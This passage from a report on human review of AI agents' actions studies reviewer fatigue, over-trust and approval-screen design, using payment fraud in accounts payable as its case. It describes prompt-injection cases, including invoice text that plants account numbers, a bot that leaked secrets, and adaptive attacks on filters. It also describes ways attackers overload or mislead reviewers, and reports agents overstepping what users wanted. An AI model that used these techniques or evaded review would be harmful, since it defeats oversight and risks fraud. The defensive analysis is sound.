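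The people who sent the reports mostly wanted the reward, so the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. It couldn't discard every report that involved AI, because Stenberg had also received a long list of real bugs that a researcher found with AI tools. Stenberg described lost time and frustration, not missed vulnerabilities, so the case shows how a review channel fills up but not how much reviewers' catch rate falls.

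Companies can also overload their own reviewers. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, describes AI tools that generate dozens of code changes a day for his staff to approve. He expects someone will eventually approve a batch just to finish it, and he considers overload a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than agents that manipulate reviewers. This is one manager's opinion, though he is describing his own team.

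### Habituation and declining vigilance

More time would solve the capacity problem, but not necessarily psychological problems such as habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequences. A clerk who has approved 2,000 harmless drafts may read a warning on the next one less carefully than when the warning first appeared.

Vigilance declines with time on a task. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. This finding may apply only partly to clerks who review payment drafts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments vanish quickly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A payment draft also stays on the screen,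 so a clerk whose attention lapses can look again.

Reviewers might regain vigilance within minutes of taking a break, but habituation could persist from one day to the next. A team that compares only morning and afternoon reviews would therefore miss a reviewer who has been approving almost everything for months.

### Missing what is rare

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

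Even rarer targets may be harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one of the 1,500 drafts that accounts payable receives each week is fraudulent, the rate is 0.07%. The comparison is loose because a clerk compares names and numbers instead of searching a picture, and because players had less practice with the rarest items.

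People could miss rare targets more often because they become worse at distinguishing a target from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two explanations. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets showed no reliable change (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37).

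A clerk would then reject a draft over a slightly odd explanation when fraud is common, but not when the last fraud was months ago. Training the clerk to recognise false invoices might help less than expected, because the clerk can already see that the invoice is odd.

The reported average shift is probably an overestimate. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results were less likely to be published, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, so few covered anything as rare as fraud in accounts payable. The shift was also larger when people got feedback on every answer, since most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Clerks rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the effect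 for them.

Experience offers little protection against missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments that tested remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Adding a third clerk would therefore shorten the queue but might not help reviewers catch rare targets.

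Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a motor habit, in which people give the usual answer before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses to drifting attention. The cause matters for the approval screen because a confirmation step might catch a hasty click but wouldn't restore a reviewer's attention.

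### Trusting the machine's advice

Over-trust, which psychologists call automation bias, depends on who or what made the suggestion. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for this bias in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it did not report and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

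Both errors are possible in accounts payable. If the approval screen highlights unusual amounts, a clerk may stop checking the account numbers, which it doesn't highlight. If model B writes that the supplier confirmed the new account, the clerk may not open the email to check. Over-trust can affect even a rested clerk with only ten drafts to review.

### OWASP's threat T10

OWASP lists attacks on reviewers as threat T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". It covers attacks that exploit the limits of human attention or compromise the interface through which people supervise agents. OWASP gives three scenarios:

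- **A manipulated interface.** The attacker changes what the reviewer sees, so that important information is hidden or a decision appears in a false context. In accounts payable, the screen might show the new account number without the old one.
- **Overload.** The attacker creates too many tasks, artificial deadlines or overly complicated decisions, and the tired reviewer rushes.
- **Damaged trust.** The attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know which information to believe.

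Only overload depends on volume, so a company that limits how many drafts reach each clerk would still be exposed to over-trust and damaged trust. Those two problems are opposites, so making reviewers more suspicious of the system isn't a complete defence. Clerks who have seen many false warnings may ignore a real one.

OWASP's descriptions are short and include no measurements of how often such attacks work.

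### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The largest recent measurement comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default with "auto mode", in which a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the measurement as support for that change.

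Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

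The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval 12% to 16%). The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added six catches to the classifier's 937.

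Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A clerk who reviews 150 drafts a day reaches the fiftieth a third of the way through. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show each dangerous prompt. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, so part of the drop may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

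The 13.6% isn't an estimate for accounts payable. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and the prompts interrupted other work, whereas checking drafts is the clerks' job and they may know the suppliers. The study also gives no matching figure for how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

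Anthropic's earlier tests, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, are less favourable to the classifier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of those 52 cases were in the test because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught cases that a classifier might miss. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

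Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence that an approval prompt alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful review. The gap of 800 to 6 is far too large to be chance, and the commercial motive justifies repeating the study elsewhere more than dismissing it.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many click by reflex. But if most commands are harmless, a careful user should also approve nearly all of the prompts.

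The objection is correct about the approval rate. Suppose one of the week's 1,500 payment drafts is fraudulent. Clerks who made no mistakes would approve 99.93% of the drafts, and clerks who never looked would approve 100%. That is a difference of one draft, so a manager couldn't tell from the approval rate which clerks were paying attention.

Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This shows that users read some requests, but not that they should reject more commands. A plan proposes how to do the work, so a user may reject a safe one to ask for a different approach.

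The study of testers avoids the objection because it showed every tester one command known to be dangerous and measured the share who caught it. That catch rate doesn't depend on how many other commands were harmless. A company can measure its own clerks' catch rate by planting test items.

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands. If they had rejected commands at the users' ordinary rate of 3%, they would have stopped about 32. This rough comparison suggests that they weren't clicking entirely at random. After 50 prompts, however, their catch rate was 5%, close to the ordinary rejection rate.

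### Reviewers who turn off the review

Some people stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and flaws that had caused no known harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. Some reports had both problems. One typical prompt showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but not what the script would do.

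These figures come from reports that people chose to publish, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. They do show that faster or more attentive reviewers would not have solved every case, because some prompts left out information the reviewers needed. An approval screen that omits the supplier's old account number has the same flaw.

### Approval of agents' code on GitHub

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in ordinary work. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes from AI agents on GitHub over seven months. They divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the group with the least experience and 42.4% in the group with the most.

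Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This figure is more reliable because it compares the same people at different times. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. A growing workload may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have approved by habit and looked less carefully. Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with workload, because written comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

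More approvals and fewer comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers read less carefully, because better code would also give them fewer faults to write about. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during the period, which may have improved their code, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

Some other results make it less likely that better code is the whole explanation. The typical change stayed about the same size, so the work hadn't obviously become easier. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But better agents would also explain the difference between approval of human-written and agent-written code.

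The typical delay between a submission and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think submissions probably waited longer in a queue, though the increase could also mean more careful reading. Accounts payable can avoid this ambiguity by recording both when a draft arrives and when a clerk opens it.

The study therefore shows that reviewers approved more as they gained experience, but not that they missed more faults.

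### When more review makes a process less safe

If reviewing harmless items uses up attention, sending every action to a person could be less safe than sending only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge.

Turan first tested how far reviewers agree about risk, using three language models that played a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic model called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The result gives some indication of how instructions change a model's judgement, but it doesn't measure agreement between people.

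Turan then simulated a reviewer who grows tired. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth review is:

the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

C is the number of items a person can review before tiring. Until then, the chance of catching a problem stays at 100%. With a C of 25, the chance is 100% through item 25, 60% at item 45, and 20% from item 65 onwards.

With this reviewer, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions ran without review. Both figures are high because the program that scored the risks did poorly on these hard cases. A reviewer who could handle 50 items before tiring did best when sent 72% of the actions.

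The simulation also showed how an attacker could exploit the reviewer with a flood of harmless actions. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, a flood of 50 gave one harmful action a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer remained fully reliable until the flood reached about 100 actions.

Turan presents these as results of a model, not observations of people. The fall in safety follows from the assumption that each review beyond the limit makes the next one worse. The assumed starting point of 100% is also generous, as Turan acknowledges. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. A company can't use the simulation's 64% as a target, because the best share depends on how quickly its own clerks tire and how well its software picks out the risky drafts.

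## Testing and repairing a human review step

A company can test how well its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting harmless imitations among the requests they review. In accounts payable, an imitation might be a draft that changes an invented supplier's account number with no sign that the supplier asked for the change. The testers know which drafts they planted, so they can calculate the share that the clerks catch.

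### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the principle to a 1964 text by Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the airport version, called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who reports a threat learns immediately whether the software put it there. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate is too low.

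*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that these scores reflect how well reviewers detect real threats. It analyses 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real items. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. Planted items are therefore good for comparing one period with another, but they probably overstate how well reviewers detect real threats.

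Some planted X-ray images are easy to recognise as fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and found a flaw in 34%, such as a gun lying where no one would hide it. The effect on scores seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a test of 83 other screeners and estimates that correcting badly aligned items would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted drafts could have similar flaws, for example if none of the invented suppliers has any earlier invoices. Before the test, someone who knows the work but isn't taking part should try to pick out the planted drafts from a pile of real ones.

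Planted images test only how well screeners read X-rays, so airports still need covert tests, which can also cover hand searches. Accounts payable also needs both kinds of test. A false invoice sent by email tests the whole process, but the models may stop it before a clerk sees it. Testers have to put finished drafts directly into the clerks' queue to measure the review step.

### Agreeing the test and making it safe

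The head of accounts payable, the security team and the staff representatives should agree in writing on what the test records, who sees the results and when the team deletes them. The agreement should rule out any effect on pay, discipline or appraisals. It should also limit the extra work and let any clerk ask for a pause. The company should check what employment law requires before it monitors staff.

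The clerks should know that planted drafts will appear during a stated period, but not exactly when or what they will look like. The airport's screeners also knew about the monitoring. Knowing about the test may make the clerks a little more careful than usual, but the company would lose their trust if they later discovered a secret one.

The clerks work in a live queue, so a wrong approval must not lead to a payment. Two separate blocks make such a payment unlikely. The planting program removes each planted draft after the clerk's decision and before the payment run, and the payment system refuses every test account number. Before the live test, the testers should approve some planted drafts themselves on a copy of the system, switching off each block in turn to check that the other works alone. The drafts contain no injected instructions or code, because the test concerns only the clerks'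 decisions. When a clerk rejects a planted draft, a message explains that it was a test, so that nobody wastes time investigating it.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted harmful drafts that the clerks stop | A fall as the load rises |
| Wrongful rejections | Share of good drafts that the clerks reject | A rise, which can hide behind a good catch rate |
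| Time per item | From opening a draft to the decision | Very short reviews, especially of changes to bank details |
| Age of the backlog | Age of the oldest unreviewed draft at the end of each day | Growth from one day to the next |
| Escalations | Share of drafts that the clerks pass to a supervisor | A fall because clerks have no time, or a rise that moves the overload to the supervisor |
| Unanswered requests | What happens to a planted draft that nobody opens before the deadline | Automatic approval |

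Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, points out that reviewers can raise their catch rate just by flagging items more readily. Suppose the clerks' catch rate rises from 80% to 90%, but they also reject 12% of good drafts instead of 2%. They have become more suspicious, but may be no better at recognising fraud. At 300 drafts a day, they would also reject about 36 good supplier invoices daily.

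A third person can count wrongful rejections by checking a sample of the real drafts the clerks rejected. The testers can also plant a few harmless drafts that look slightly odd, such as an invoice from a supplier that has really moved.

### How many items to plant

Suppose the clerks catch 80% of planted drafts on normal days, and the team wants to know whether a higher load reduces this to 60%. The number of planted drafts needed at each load is:

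n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two catch rates and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the load has no effect. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. With a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and m = 0.7, the result is just over 81, so the team needs 82 planted drafts at each load.

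Six planted drafts a day would be 2% of the clerks' 300, which is within the range that airports use. At that rate, 82 drafts take 14 working days at each load. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

| The catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted drafts at each load | Working days at six a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 293 | 49 |
| 60% | 82 | 14 |
| 40% | 23 | 4 |

The formula treats each decision as independent, but one bad day can affect all six drafts planted that day, so the team should regard 82 as a minimum. It should also keep the share of planted drafts the same at every load, because people miss rare items more often. At 380 drafts a day, this means planting eight instead of six.

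### Raising the load in steps

The team first measures 14 normal days, when the clerks are busy 75% of the time and have time for 15 phone calls to suppliers. It then adds harmless test invoices to bring the total to 340 drafts a day, which keeps the clerks busy 85% of the time and leaves time for nine calls. Later it raises the total to 380, which keeps them busy 95% of the time and leaves time for three. The extra invoices take 42 hours of the clerks' time in total. A company that can't spare this could skip the 340-draft step. A second normal period at the end would show whether the clerks had simply become better at recognising the test.

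Studies of airport screeners suggest that workload affects detection more than session length does. In a four-month field study in Buser's thesis, screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, and their catch rate fell over time only when they had to check many images per minute. In her laboratory study, screeners' performance did not decline over an hour, with or without breaks, although EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes an earlier study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload. The accounts-payable team should record how long each clerk has been working, so that it can check whether clerks also catch less over time when their workload is high.

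A higher load also makes it easier for a real fraud to get through. While the test invoices are in the queue, a third person should check every approved change to a real supplier's bank details before the payment run. The stop conditions in the scope document still apply, and the test pauses whenever a clerk asks. The test should also stop if the clerks catch ten or fewer of the first 20 planted drafts at a new load. This would happen less than 1% of the time if their true catch rate were still 80%, but 87% of the time if it had fallen to 40%.

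A one-day flood of 200 extra invoices shows how the review step handles overload, but reveals very little about the catch rate. If the clerks catch three of that day's six planted drafts, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 19% to 81%. That day's 500 drafts need 750 minutes of review, and the clerks have 600, so the team can see which drafts wait, whether anyone warns the supervisor, and what the software does with drafts that pass their deadline.

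### Planting more items, or testing away from live work

The team could plant 30 drafts a day and finish each load in three days, but one draft in ten would then be bad, and the clerks would learn to expect them. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms. Ten per cent is far less extreme, but it would also make the clerks flag more drafts. The test would therefore overstate their catch rate on ordinary days, when fraud is rare.

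Clerks may also learn what the planted drafts look like. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screeners and how much from familiar images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Planting drafts changes the review step being tested. Airports plant images partly to keep screeners alert, so a good result applies to a review step that includes planted items. If the company stops planting drafts after the test, the catch rate may fall. Continuing to plant one or two a day would preserve some of the benefit with little extra work.

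A simulation avoids most of the danger. The clerks spend a morning on a copy of the queue, where the team can plant many bad drafts and raise the load far above what live work would allow. But the clerks know that no money is at stake, and no phone calls interrupt them, so only the live test can show what share of bad drafts they catch on a working day. Simulation is still a good way to compare two approval screens, because both are tested under the same artificial conditions.

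### Why the results should judge the process

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted images it takes to tell individual screeners apart. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), and the airport data followed this formula closely. On average, a screener had to see 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. In the last six months of the data, 82% of the screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8.

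Each accounts-payable clerk sees about three planted drafts a day, so reaching 214 would take 72 working days. The airport's figures won't transfer exactly, but 14 days is clearly too short. If one clerk catches 35 of 41 planted drafts (85%) and the other catches 29 (71%), the difference could be due to chance, because there is more than a 10% chance that two equally good clerks would differ by at least that much.

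Even a precise individual score would be unfair to a clerk, who doesn't control the number of drafts, the staffing or the design of the screen. A clerk who fears a bad score can also spoil the test by rejecting anything unusual or warning a colleague that a planted draft has arrived. The team should report only the combined result and store individual decisions without names. With two clerks, this protects them only if neither learns their own total, since either could subtract it from the combined result to work out the other's.

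If one clerk really is careless, a supervisor can deal with it through ordinary training and conversation. A test that both clerks trust is more useful for repairing the review step.

### Showing the effect of an action

A reviewer can't catch a problem that the screen doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with invoices. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

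Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
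| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained identical facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new arrangement, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have had no effect. When problems depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

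The study recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and showed them far more unsafe requests than a clerk would see. It also wasn't preregistered, so the researchers didn't publish their planned analysis in advance. The study provides fairly good evidence for showing reviewers the relevant facts, but only suggestive evidence about the best arrangement.

For a change of bank details, the screen could show the old and new account numbers, the source of the request, whether anyone has called the supplier, and the total of the waiting payments that would go to the new account. The last screen in the study took 17 seconds longer to review than the first. If a fuller screen added that much time to each of 300 drafts, it would take 85 minutes of the clerks' day, so it makes sense to reserve it for risky changes.

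### Binding the approval to the action

A clear screen is of little use if the system then does something other than what the reviewer approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that an approval protects an action only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval applies to exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already contain a version of the second condition. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

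Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the systems it acts on. The gateway stores the requested action, creates the approval screen from the stored details, and carries out only that stored version after approval. In scripted tests, attacks that changed or reused an action after approval succeeded every time against approvals that weren't tied to specific details, and never against the full gateway. They also examined ten software packages for running agents. In four of the eight cases where they could measure it, someone could still change what the agent did after a reviewer had approved the action.

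Who writes the review screen also affects which requests are refused. Fifteen current language models reviewed 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the gateway's screen, but none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

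The researchers modelled human reviewers with simple programs and assumed error rates, so the study can't show how often a real clerk would notice the same details. For a simulated reviewer who believed whatever the agent wrote, the gateway's screen didn't help if it also displayed the agent's explanation. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the screen, but only 5% of the time after the researchers removed the explanation from it.

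In accounts payable, model B's explanation should therefore be hidden by default or clearly separated from facts that come from the database. Binding would also repair one of the eight paths, the one in which someone changes a supplier's account while an approved payment is waiting. The payment system would compare the current account number with the one the clerk approved and refuse the payment if they differed.

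### Fewer requests and limits per source

Removing routine requests gives the clerks more time for the others. Suppose 120 of the 300 daily drafts are small payments that match a purchase order and go to an unchanged account. A program could approve these, which would free 180 minutes of the clerks' time, enough for 18 phone calls. The program should rank the remaining drafts by fixed facts such as the amount and the age of the account, with changes of bank details first. A risk label written by model B would be a poor basis for ranking because injected text could influence it.

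An attacker could try to stay below the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated attacks, this always worked unless there was also a limit on the combined total, which stopped it every time. The program should therefore add up each supplier's automatic payments over a week or a month and limit the total.

The evidence that fewer requests improve decisions is weaker. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who grew tired, attacks succeeded 35% of the time if the system asked about everything and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in the second case used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies depended on how quickly the reviewer was assumed to tire. The best share to review in Turan's simulation varied in a similar way.

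Limits per source restrict how much of the queue one outsider can fill. The accounts-payable system might accept ten drafts a day from each registered supplier and 30 from all unknown senders combined, and hold the rest in a second queue. Unknown senders share one limit because an attacker can easily create more email addresses. However, an attacker who uses up the 30 places delays genuine new suppliers, so somebody should check the second queue each day.

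Limits don't stop a flood completely. In the simulation, flooding succeeded every time without limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them, because each request that got through gave an imperfect reviewer another chance to make a mistake. None of the seven software packages the researchers could measure had any limit within a run.

### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce requests is to let people write standing rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. People in the third group first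 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The rules made protection worse. The third group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the third group trailed the first by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and the second by 14.5 points. The gap from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

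This was mostly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. Users themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the unwanted ones. Yan can't say why, because the requests users saw depended on the rules they had chosen.

The simulated day had no real consequences, and the four categories were broad. The agent overstepped on its own, so the study didn't test attacks by outsiders. Recruitment for the third group continued after random assignment ended, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The study still gives reason to doubt that people become better protected just by writing the rules.

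A useful rule for accounts payable determines whether a change can go ahead. "Never change bank details without a call to the number already on file" does this, provided the software refuses the change until a clerk has recorded the call, whereas "Ask a clerk about new bank details" only creates another draft to review.

### When nobody answers

If nobody reviews a draft before its deadline, the system should refuse it. Refusing a change of bank details leaves the old account in place. An ordinary invoice can stay on hold while the system alerts a supervisor, because the supplier still needs to be paid. None of the three studies tested deadlines on human reviewers, so this argument rests on the fact that a company can correct a late payment more easily than a payment to a criminal.

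Refusal by default lets an attacker use a flood to delay payments, which is another reason for per-source limits. Testers can check the rule by leaving a planted draft unanswered, then trying to approve it after the deadline to confirm that nothing happens.

### Automated screening and its weaknesses

A program can also check drafts before people see them. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. In tests on two small models, with 120 attacked runs each, it cut the harmful actions that went ahead from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks. These results and the high catch rate of Anthropic's classifier are a good argument for automated screening.

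Attackers can fool automated screeners too. When Hossain and colleagues tested their screening program against attacks adapted to it, it detected 75% of multi-step violations, down from 86%, and the number of harmful actions that went ahead rose from 6 to 12. With incomplete logs, it detected only 64%, and because it blocked whatever it couldn't judge, the agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks. In Kodathala and colleagues' test, language models that read the agent's own description caught less than a third of the harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on filters, described earlier, are further evidence of this risk.

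A screener is harder to fool if it never reads text that the attacker can influence. A program that compares the account number in a draft with the supplier record can't follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. A model can then judge the cases that fixed rules can't settle, using facts from the database instead of model B's explanation. A change of bank details should still require the phone call, even if the screening model approves it.

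Good screening also makes fraud harder for the clerks to spot, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. If a screener stops nine out of ten fraudulent drafts and passes all the good ones, the clerks will meet a real fraud about once in ten weeks instead of once a week. The company should keep planting drafts after the screener to measure the clerks alone. It should also plant drafts before the screener to measure the two together, since the drafts that fool the screener may also be the ones that fool the clerks.

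## Choosing a fix

In the tests of hidden invoice text, an account number presented as "missing" information reached model B's draft in 15 of 50 runs. The team could block the exact sentence the testers used, but that wouldn't stop paraphrases. A better-trained model might ignore account numbers offered in this way, which would weaken the whole technique. Or the supplier database could reject any new account number that nobody has confirmed with the supplier, so that no invoice text alone could change the record.

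Blocking attacks one at a time can take many rounds. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked Anthropic's own automated workflow on GitHub. A bot read a bug report, ran shell commands from it and posted the output publicly. Anthropic fixed each hole Meged reported, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets through a channel that all the earlier fixes had left open. He says the individual decisions were reasonable. The bot approved a command because it looked safe and published the output because that was the default, but together these decisions leaked data.

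Closing a whole path usually costs the company some useful function, so a narrower repair is sometimes the better choice.

### Training the model to resist

Developers train models on past attacks, and the newest models resist far more of them. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan. In tests by Dingeto and Leeney, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. They credit training for the gap, but basing the scenarios on attacks that worked on Haiku probably exaggerates it.

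A company that rents a model gets this protection without losing any function, unless the model becomes too cautious. In the experiments for *Learning to Inject* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, and the paper suggests training models to do this for sensitive operations. In accounts payable, however, the clerks would have to answer the questions.

Training a model to resist injection can fail when an attack looks like ordinary work. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports on three flaws that Cato AI Labs found and Microsoft has since fixed. Copilot rejected a direct instruction hidden in an email but followed the same instruction when it appeared as a routine business requirement. The PIPETTE study found that training on a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer model.

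### Filters and detectors

A filter examines text before the model reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences of various kinds against an attacker who could see only whether an attack had worked. A language model used those results to rewrite each attack six times. The table shows success rates against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

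| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

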